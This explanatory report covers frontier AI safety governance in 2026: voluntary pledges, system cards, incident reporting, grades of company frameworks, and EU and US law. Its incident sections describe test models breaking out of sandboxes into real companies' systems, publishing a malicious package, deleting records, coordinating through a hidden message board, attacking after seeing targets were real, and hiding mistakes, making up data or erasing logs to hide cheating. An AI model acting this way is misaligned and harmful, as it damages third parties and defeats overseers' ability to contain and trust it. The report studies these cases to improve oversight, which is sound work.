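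The signatories mostly defended the Accord as a beginning. Zuckerberg said it wasn't "the only thing we will ever do", and stressed that the public needs confidence in the technology (Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Public confidence was low at the time. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey published a week earlier, three-quarters of Americans said AI companies had not done enough to prevent major damage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start" and said ways to address AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion. Jensen Huang of Nvidia saw no conflict between innovation and safety. In these remarks, none of the three answered the objection about enforcement, though Amodei came close to conceding it.

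David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued that security laws would punish companies that neglected problems. This argument has some merit, because a company that breaks a public promise may face claims that it misled customers or investors. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, as Duball notes. But safety advocates replied that such laws apply only after harm has occurred. A court would also struggle to decide whether a company had broken a promise as vague as "robust internal controls". When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with wrongdoing, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims by businesses.

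Wheeler (2026) notes in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight, which seems to be the more serious problem. Making the pact's current text legally binding would not fix this, because a company could still meet its terms with a weak monitor, a narrow audit and a committee that meets once a year.

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, has welcomed independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. Heron's managers could then no longer keep a bad audit to themselves until after the launch. The agency would need the power to act on the audit and staff who could understand it.

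## Publishing safety information and reporting incidents

Few people outside a frontier developer will read an auditor's report on the company. Customers, researchers and most governments rely on what the company publishes, mainly a system card for each major model and an account of anything that later goes wrong.

### What belongs in a system card

A useful system card lets a reader follow the company's reasoning from its tests to its decision to release the model, and see where that reasoning might fail.

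| The card should give | Because |
|---|---|
| The version tested, and how it differs from the one on sale | Further training can change what a model does |
| Methods, including tools, prompts and number of attempts | A weak setup makes a model look safer than it is |
| Results, with margins of error | A handful of clean runs rules out very little |
| Safeguards, and whether they were on during each test | Results without them show what a thief would get |
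| Remaining risks | No set of safeguards stops everything |
| The reasons for release, and who decided | Readers can then judge the decision as well as the scores |

Meta's cards for its Muse Spark models cover much of this. In the card for a version called Muse Spark Contemplating, Meta summarises the risks, compares the model with the company's risk thresholds and with similar models, and describes how it decided to deploy the model. That card repeats only some of the tests from the main Muse Spark card, so a careful reader needs to read both. The main card's appendices list test configurations, prompts and confidence intervals.

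Meta and Anthropic have published different kinds of useful evidence on hacking. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic included CyberGym and ExploitBench, two benchmarks of how well a model finds new software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Readers can compare different models' scores on such benchmarks if the test settings were similar. In the main Muse Spark card, Meta reports how often the model refused cyber tasks and how often the tests ran into errors, which helps readers tell whether the model refused a task or couldn't do it. A good card would have both kinds of evidence. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) also covers cybersecurity for the next version, which was soon in the news for breaking into another company.

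Even a thorough system card can miss serious risks. Anthropic's earlier cards had described mild recklessness, such as a model searching for users' login details, but Anthropic admits that its checks before release did not reveal anything as serious as the break-ins it disclosed in 2026. It had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the target was real.

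The OECD's reporting scheme for the Hiroshima code covers a whole organisation rather than a single model. Its questionnaire has a section on governance and incident management. The answers can show whether a company has a process for handling incidents, but companies don't use the scheme to report individual incidents.

### What counts as an incident

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. If the event could plausibly have led to harm but did not, the OECD calls it a hazard, which is close to what engineers call a near miss.

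The OECD also runs a public monitor that sorts events into these two groups. Its entries, such as OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), have AI-written summaries and a warning that they do not represent the organisation's official views. The AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* page is a similar record from an independent project. Neither collection can include incidents that companies have kept secret.

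California's law uses a much narrower definition. Of its four kinds of reportable incident, three require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape control in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A model could therefore break into three companies and copy their data without clearly triggering the duty to report. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that some of its models tried to erase or alter their own logs to hide cheating, which might come closer to the fourth kind.

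### From warning sign to public report

Once someone notices a problem, a sensible process would go roughly like this:

1. Staff stop the activity and preserve the logs.
2. Someone with authority to halt the work judges how serious it is.
3. The company tells whoever the model has harmed or exposed, ideally within a day or two, because they may need to change passwords.
4. It tells a government body, by whatever deadline the law sets.
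5. It warns other companies that use the same software or the same outside tester.
6. It publishes a short account and corrects it as the investigation goes on.

Near misses need a less punitive reporting process, because people have to volunteer them. In American aviation, operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents. For lesser events, pilots, controllers and mechanics can send a confidential report to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the lessons. It helps that NASA does not regulate airlines. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

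AI has no equivalent, though companies have begun to report publicly on some less serious incidents. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six cases in which its models hid mistakes or made up data, and explained how it would report such cases in future (Constantin, 2026, *Not solved*). It was also introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

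### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, models from four companies entered real outside systems while taking hacking tests.

| Case | When it happened | When the company learned of it | When the company's role became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI, a test by the firm Irregular | Not stated | 29 July | 4 August |
| Anthropic, first three cases | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
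| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | 9 September |
| Meta | Not stated | Not stated | 5 August |
| Google, three cases | May | Late July | 18 September |

The isolation failed in two ways. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment by exploiting an unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with software packages (OpenAI, 2026). The other cases all happened in tests built or run by Irregular, whose machines were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had been told that they had no internet access. In some of these tests, the invented target had the same name as a real company. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

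AISI had a related problem in July. It had deliberately given models internet access without telling them clearly how they could use it. AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions, two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another company's model. In one of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that the other company's agent had left exposed. AISI detected the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour, but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, according to OpenAI (2026).

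### Anthropic's revised account

Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three intrusions within a day. The two affected organisations that it could contact had not noticed them. The worst exposure of outsiders' data occurred when Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of real records. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

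In July, Anthropic blamed the test setup more than the models. It said that Claude had mistaken the systems for part of the exercise, and was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped once it identified a target as real.

The September assessment withdrew much of this. Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points within the incident and gave it clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model usually kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model also kept attacking in most of its reruns, so it may originally have stopped by luck. Anthropic concluded that its models had shown "biased reasoning" and recklessness, and that it should not have inferred so much about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote. The assessment also mentions that Opus 4.7 deleted records, a fact the July report had left out.

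The first search had also missed a set of transcripts, which contained the fourth case. Anthropic noticed them in August while preparing material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic's July report gave the affected companies and other developers a timely warning, and the September report explained the behaviour better. These corrections are not a good reason to publish later, but companies should label early explanations as provisional, especially when they make the company or its model look better.

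### Warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in one day after learning that its models were responsible. Hugging Face had published its own account on 16 July, before either company knew this.

OpenAI had received several warnings before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and use the package service as a message board for communicating with other agents. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking evaluation in which agents were using the message board and probing the network, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents overloaded the package service on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and a day later agents were on the internet again.

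The leaders handling the July response did not know how significant the message board was, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI now plans to define who can order a halt and which behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. It did not publish an account of the same model's earlier escapes from test environments until the week it disclosed the break-in (Fortune, 2026), so outsiders could not use those escapes as a warning.

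### What Meta and Google disclosed

Meta published much less. It said a model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" after Irregular's mistake gave it internet access, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The technology news site The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the other company's internal environment. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) dates Meta's disclosure to 5 August, but Fortune (2026) reports that Meta confirmed the incident after The Information's story on 6 August. In her letter, the senator questioned Meta's containment, monitoring and rules for approving tests with weaker safeguards.

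Google said nothing publicly about its three cases for about seven weeks after Irregular told it about them, then confirmed them on 18 September after a report in the Wall Street Journal. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said the company had contacted the affected organisations and worked with its testing partner on changes. Google also said that Gemini had caused no damage and had stopped each time it identified a target as real, but did not say which Gemini model was involved (TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026)). Gemini may well have stopped as Google described, but Anthropic's reruns show why outsiders would want to see the transcripts before being much reassured.

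### What an agreed rule would have required

Suppose the companies had agreed at the start of 2026 to report any unauthorised entry by a model into an outside system, even if it did no damage. The developer would tell those affected and a government body within 72 hours of discovering it, and the public within 30 days. Outside testers would tell the developer within 72 hours. Serious warning signs would be reported to the government body in confidence, also within 72 hours.

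OpenAI would have met the deadlines for notifying Hugging Face and the public. Anthropic found its first three cases on a Friday and contacted the affected organisations on the Monday, about as late as the rule allows. It was still trying to reach one of them when it published. AISI would have been about three days late in telling OpenAI. Google would have had to disclose publicly by late August, about three weeks before it did. Meta has not published the dates needed to tell whether it would have complied.

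The rule on reporting warning signs might have mattered most. OpenAI would have had to report the 27 June alert by the end of the month, 11 days before its agents got into Hugging Face. A government official might then have asked why the run was still going, though that would not have guaranteed a different decision.

If the deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, a company that never checks its logs never has to report anything. Anthropic's January case went unnoticed for seven months. So the rule would also need to require regular reviews of test logs.

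### Warning rival companies

The Irregular cases strongly support sharing information between competitors. All four of Anthropic's cases came from the environments of one evaluation partner, Irregular, and the earliest was in January. If anyone had spotted it then and warned Irregular's other clients, they might have prevented Google's three cases in May. Once Anthropic found the problem, the companies shared the warning quickly. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later.

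AI companies already share some safety information. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of these companies, signed an agreement in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Anthropic also passes what it learns about criminals' use of Claude to authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

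The newer promises are weaker than they might seem. According to the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, signatories of the Paris Declaration of November 2026 "recognize the value" of sharing incidents and early signals of serious harm, including between AI companies. They also agree that it is worth exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The White House Accord's clause on unintended access, as Mascellino reports it, requires preventing such incidents, not warning others about them.

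Competition law is a smaller obstacle to sharing incident reports than companies sometimes suggest. American competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. A warning that a test environment is connected to the internet contains nothing about prices or sales. Agreeing to delay products or swapping launch dates would be much riskier, so companies should keep those subjects out of incident reports.

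### Employees who raise concerns

Many problems will reach the public or the board only if an employee speaks up. An employee may start with a manager, but if the manager is the problem, the employee needs another route, such as a board committee or a government office.

California requires large frontier developers to give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. It also bans retaliation against employees who report a serious danger, but only if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors, and engineers who come across a problem while doing other work, may have to rely on general whistleblower law. That law mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, and much dangerous conduct in AI is still legal. Thirteen current and former employees of frontier companies made this point in an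 open letter in June 2024.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said a memo to the board about poor security had contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to it. An outsider can't settle a dispute like that. California's law helps by shifting the burden of proof. Once a covered employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

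Secrecy agreements can silence people even after they leave a company. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had told departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and dropped the practice. Developers need staff to keep model weights and customers' data secret, but their agreements can require this while stating plainly that employees may report safety concerns to regulators.

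In the Paris Declaration, governments promised "secure and confidential channels" for whistleblowers who raise concerns about systemic risks on reasonable grounds. These channels could help people whom California law does not cover, if governments set them up and staff them with people who understand the reports.

### What companies may reasonably withhold

Companies have some good reasons to withhold details. A full account of a break-in can teach others how to repeat it, and Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations whose systems its models had entered. Test methods and unreleased models are trade secrets. Companies also worry that lawyers will quote a frank report in court, and OpenAI already faces a class action over Hugging Face.

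Confidential reporting addresses most concerns about disclosure. A government body could receive the full logs, other developers a technical warning, and the public a short summary. Anthropic's agreement with METR suggests that companies can accept giving outsiders extensive access. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information with it. The first term is eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it.

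Fear of lawsuits is harder to deal with. A law similar to the aviation scheme could stop courts from using near-miss reports as evidence, but it should not protect a company from claims by people its model has harmed. A separate government office would be a better recipient for the reports than AISI, because AISI's own tests can go wrong, as they did in July.

Once a company has fixed the fault and told the victims, it rarely needs to keep secret the dates, the model, the kind of system the model entered, or the damage. Irregular said in September that it had fixed all known problems on its side "weeks ago". It is hard to see what security purpose Google served by not naming the model at that point.

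## Whether companies have kept their promises

Companies decide most of what the public learns about their models, so outsiders can check some promises far more easily than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework. Judging the framework's quality requires a standard to compare it with. Outsiders usually can't see whether staff follow the framework unless something goes wrong in public.

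| Question | Evidence that can answer it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company publish what it promised? | Its website, with dates | People disagree about what counts as a framework |
| Is the policy good? | A close reading against a fixed standard | Graders choose the standard |
| Did the company follow the policy? | Internal records, audits, staff accounts, incidents | Outsiders rarely see the records |

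A single score for "keeping promises" would hide how much each company promised. A company that published a policy on time and followed it perfectly could score higher than one that promised a great deal and missed one deadline, even if the first company's policy committed it to almost nothing.

### Which Seoul signatories have published a framework

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), gives 10 February 2025 as the deadline for the frameworks promised at Seoul. According to METR, twelve of the twenty signatories had published one by December 2025.

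| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

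Of the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, ten kept their promise to explain how they will manage severe risks from their most advanced models, though some missed the deadline. Counting IBM and Samsung would raise the total to twelve, but neither company's document gives this explanation.

The six missing frameworks don't all matter equally. Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff two months before Inflection signed, and Inflection may have had no frontier model to write a policy for. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) are still building large models. Neither had published a framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires signatories to give a framework to European officials, so it may have one that the public can't read. That would not fulfil a promise to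 publish. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed at Seoul, so they have broken no promise by not publishing a framework, but outsiders know just as little about how they would handle a dangerous model.

### How good the frameworks are

Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, graded the twelve published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria based on aviation and nuclear practices that Campos and colleagues had adapted for AI. One criterion is whether the company states the greatest risk it will accept. The researchers scored each company on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment) and published their reasons. The criteria fall into four groups that count equally toward the total.

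| Group of criteria | Lowest and highest company | Median | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7–32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 5–28% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 5–41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 7–49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 8–34% | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%.

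The last column shows the total of the best scores that any company achieved on each criterion. It includes, for instance, Anthropic's executive in charge of its safety policy, G42's risk committee, OpenAI's board oversight and Nvidia's safety drills. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, probably because banks and power companies worked out how to run risk committees long ago. Methods for analysing AI risk are harder to copy.

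Even so, 54% may be harder to reach than it looks. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the company with the best score was not one of the five that the researchers consider closest to the frontier. A company with weaker models can promise more, since it is less likely to have to act on the promise soon.

Anthropic's score of 34% measures how much of SaferAI's ideal the company had put in writing, in a version of its policy that it has since replaced. Firm wording scored higher than "may" or "as appropriate". The score doesn't measure how safe Anthropic's models are or how many of its promises it has kept, because the researchers did not check whether companies followed their policies. They also could not tell whether a company had set a threshold too high or would choose an incompetent auditor. They deliberately chose a demanding ideal, so low scores are not very surprising for a young industry.

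Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet named, and the other three scored 10% or less. None of the twelve promised to let outside testers report their findings without interference.

The graders had some ties to what they graded. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. Three of the graders also helped devise the standard behind the criteria. The graders published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can at least check G42's.

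### The 2023 promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring what companies had done. By July 2024, sixteen companies had made the eight White House promises, more than twice the original seven. The researchers split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against evidence each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 76% of the time. The whole team settled the rest. Many disagreements arose because the promises were vague.

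The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple satisfied only four (13%), but it had joined five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places.

Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%. But half of them made no models that produce sound or images, so they could score full marks without doing anything. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

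Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none scored full marks, as it also reports.) They did second worst on rewarding outsiders who find flaws, averaging 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

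A zero here means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that they found a broken promise. The companies had promised to publish reports on their models, but had not otherwise promised to tell the public how they complied. They also have good reasons to keep security details private. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to satisfy two of the three security indicators, so the other companies could probably disclose more without helping thieves. Some zeros are also unfair because a few of the sixteen companies hardly develop models and have few weights to protect.

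Some of the points were generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if a company's other conduct worked against the promise. Meta, for example, earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also does not establish that the promises changed anything, since companies may have been doing much of this before they made them.

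### Grades for whole companies

The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index grades nine companies on 37 indicators, which go well beyond promises to subjects such as test results, safety research, lawsuits over harm to users and military work. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, from A to F, and could weigh the indicators within an area as they liked. Each company's overall grade is the average of its grades in six areas.

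Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The Future of Life Institute's survey provides information about implementation that published policies can't. Anthropic and Meta told the institute that they had put most of their frameworks into practice. The institute lists implementation at OpenAI and Google DeepMind as still in progress, two years after the Seoul summit. However, the companies are assessing themselves, and the institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

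The reviewers most harshly criticized promises that companies had changed. In their view, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The Seoul text allows a company to change its approach if it publishes the reasons, so a company can change a promise openly without breaking it. Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its unconditional pause, but Stelling and colleagues found no such clear justification when xAI and Google DeepMind loosened parts of their frameworks in 2025.

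Google DeepMind revised its framework that September and presented the new version as stronger, but two graders judged the changes differently. The Future of Life Institute credited the update with covering manipulation, misaligned models and internal use. SaferAI lowered some of the company's scores because the new text replaced three named safety councils with an "appropriate governance function" and allowed staff to justify a release partly by how little risk it added compared with competitors' models. Both assessments seem fair, since the framework covered more risks but committed the company to less.

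The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Endorsing that statement is one of the 37 indicators, and answering the institute's survey is another. The reviewers could give both little weight, but individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they did.

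| Company | Framework on paper (Stelling and colleagues) | Evidence for 2023 promises (Wang and colleagues) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | C |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | D+ |
| Google | 20% | 77% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | Did not sign | F |
| Nvidia | 16% | 50% | Not graded |
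| Cohere | 8% | 43% | Not graded |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead on all three measures, so their position probably doesn't depend on one grader's judgment. Scores can't be compared across the measures, though, because the tests differ in difficulty. OpenAI scored 83% on an easy test and 33% on a hard one.

### Three disputed cases

Accusations that a company broke a specific promise are a better guide to conduct than any average, because the company usually has to answer.

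xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, in time for Paris, and said that a final version would follow within three months. TechCrunch reported in May that the date had passed without one. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a shorter kind of system card), although its framework committed it to sharing test results, as Stelling and colleagues point out. Researchers at rival companies complained publicly. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had in fact tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities.

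xAI published a card and its final framework in August. The final text left out specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft, and Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, according to an AI Lab Watch analysis that Stelling and colleagues cite. Hendrycks's reply answers the charge that xAI did no testing, but the complaint was also that nobody could see the results. xAI had a better defence available. The draft applied only to future models that were not yet in development, so it may never have covered Grok 4. That would also mean that xAI had met the Seoul deadline with a document that bound it to nothing at the time.

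Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a model card until April. A Google product head told TechCrunch that the company considered the model an "experimental" release. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google told *Time* that it was honouring them, and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. Google's position can be defended, because the Seoul commitments set no deadline for publishing documents like the model card. But members of the public were already using the model before the card came out, and the "experimental" label did not limit what they could do with it.

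In February 2026, OpenAI and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, disagreed about what OpenAI's safety framework required for its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on goals of its own, and that OpenAI had released it without them. According to *Fortune*, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and it did not think this model could. The company said it was confident that it had complied with California's law, under which a company can be fined for breaking its own framework.

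OpenAI's staff may well have intended this reading originally, but the company wrote the rule, interpreted it, and explained its interpretation publicly only when it released the model. Outsiders who read the framework beforehand could not have known which safeguards to expect.

Checking whether a company broke a promise on a given day means finding the version of its policy in force that day, which can take some work. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. A company that removes a demanding promise before it falls due will also have a cleaner record than one that leaves it in place and fails to meet it.

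### What public documents can't show

Scores based on published documents reward disclosure, which is easily mistaken for safety. In Wang and colleagues' study, only Anthropic mentioned a programme to detect insider threats. Google, which has guarded valuable data for decades, probably has something similar, but the scoring treats undisclosed programmes as if they didn't exist. A company can also earn the point by describing a programme that barely works.

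A company that discloses its lapses can look less reliable than one that hides them. Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late. A rival that finished three weeks late and told nobody would appear to have met its deadline.

The choice of weights can also change which company ranks higher. Anthropic leads OpenAI in SaferAI's ranking only because of its governance score. Without the governance criteria, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 29%. If risk treatment counted double, Google DeepMind would overtake Meta. No weighting is obviously correct, so a difference of a point or two between companies means very little. The gap between Anthropic and Cohere would remain under any sensible weighting.

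OpenAI's record in 2026 shows how much can be missing from documents. The Future of Life Institute ranked the company first for risk assessment, using evidence that ended on 3 June. By then, OpenAI staff had already seen the first warning sign of July's break-in at Hugging Face. The reviewers graded the tests that OpenAI had described, and had no means of seeing the records that contained the warning. OpenAI's delays to its Astra model a month later are evidence in its favour, and they are also missing from the institute's index.

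Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that it was uncertain how well safety frameworks work. They noted that few outsiders had assessed whether companies comply, partly because the frameworks were new, little information was public and no standard form of audit existed. They also found a gap in the evidence on how far companies meet their voluntary commitments and what stops them. Six companies have promised to engage auditors by the end of 2026. These auditors could begin to close that gap if the companies let them compare internal records with the policy in force at the time and publish what they find.

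## Which promises should become law or industry rules

Six companies promised under the White House Accord to hire auditors, but the auditors will see only what the companies agree to show them, and a company that shows them nothing will not break any law. Some other promises are already law in the European Union and California, where developers of the largest models must manage severe risks and report serious incidents. New York will add similar duties on 1 January 2027.

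### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must test each model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice adds detail. A developer that signs it writes a safety framework and sends European officials a report on each model. It also brings in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searches for qualified evaluators and finds none.

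| | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Voluntary; published July 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Companies covered | Any that offer a model with systemic risk in the EU (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) | Those that sign | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Much the same as California |
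| Safety framework | Not mentioned by name | Yes, sent to EU officials | Yes, published and followed | Much the same as California |
| Testing | Yes, including adversarial tests | Yes, in detail | No set tests; the developer publishes summaries of its own assessments | Much the same as California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
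| Outside checks | Officials may evaluate a model themselves | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater | None of its own | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |

European officials can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. But it is too early to judge how strict enforcement will be, because officials could not use their enforcement powers until August 2026, and models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

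California's law, SB 53, is the milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 1047 would have required developers to have a means of shutting models down and to report incidents within 72 hours. SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement and relaxed the reporting deadline, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

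New York has brought back the 72-hour deadline but otherwise moved its law closer to California's. Its legislature first passed a version that banned the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the final text, from March 2026, copies California's framework duties and its definition of catastrophic risk. The source for the $1 million cap in the table is Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

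New York's law has a registration rule that California's lacks. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with a new state office and has paid its "required share", according to New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). It must renew the statement every two years. The office will sit within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers, and the attorney general can also enforce some of the duties (Davis Polk). The rule falls short of a licence because the developer doesn't have to pass a test.

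Because the laws differ, a problem that must be reported in one place may go unreported in another. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trained Heron, the invented model from earlier examples, with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and thieves copied its weights without hurting anyone. In Europe the company would have to report the theft, within five days if it had signed the code. In California it would not, because Heron would be below the compute threshold. Even if Heron were above the threshold, the company would have to report the theft there only if it led to death or injury.

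### Access before release in the United States

No federal statute sets safety duties for frontier developers. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, instead creates a voluntary arrangement. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model counts, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners.

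The developer can decline all of this. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that a president could hardly have imposed one alone, because the courts would quickly have blocked it without support from an existing statute.

The administration finished the detailed framework in early August and refused to publish it, probably in part because the tests would reveal to foreign governments which abilities worry the NSA. But the order classifies only the tests and doesn't require the rest to be secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that published export rules have long specified the encryption strength or computer speed that triggers a review, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. A similar rule for AI would let developers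 plan ahead. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, it was still unclear in October which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether a participating company may share its model with foreign governments. The last question matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, which depends on early access to American models.

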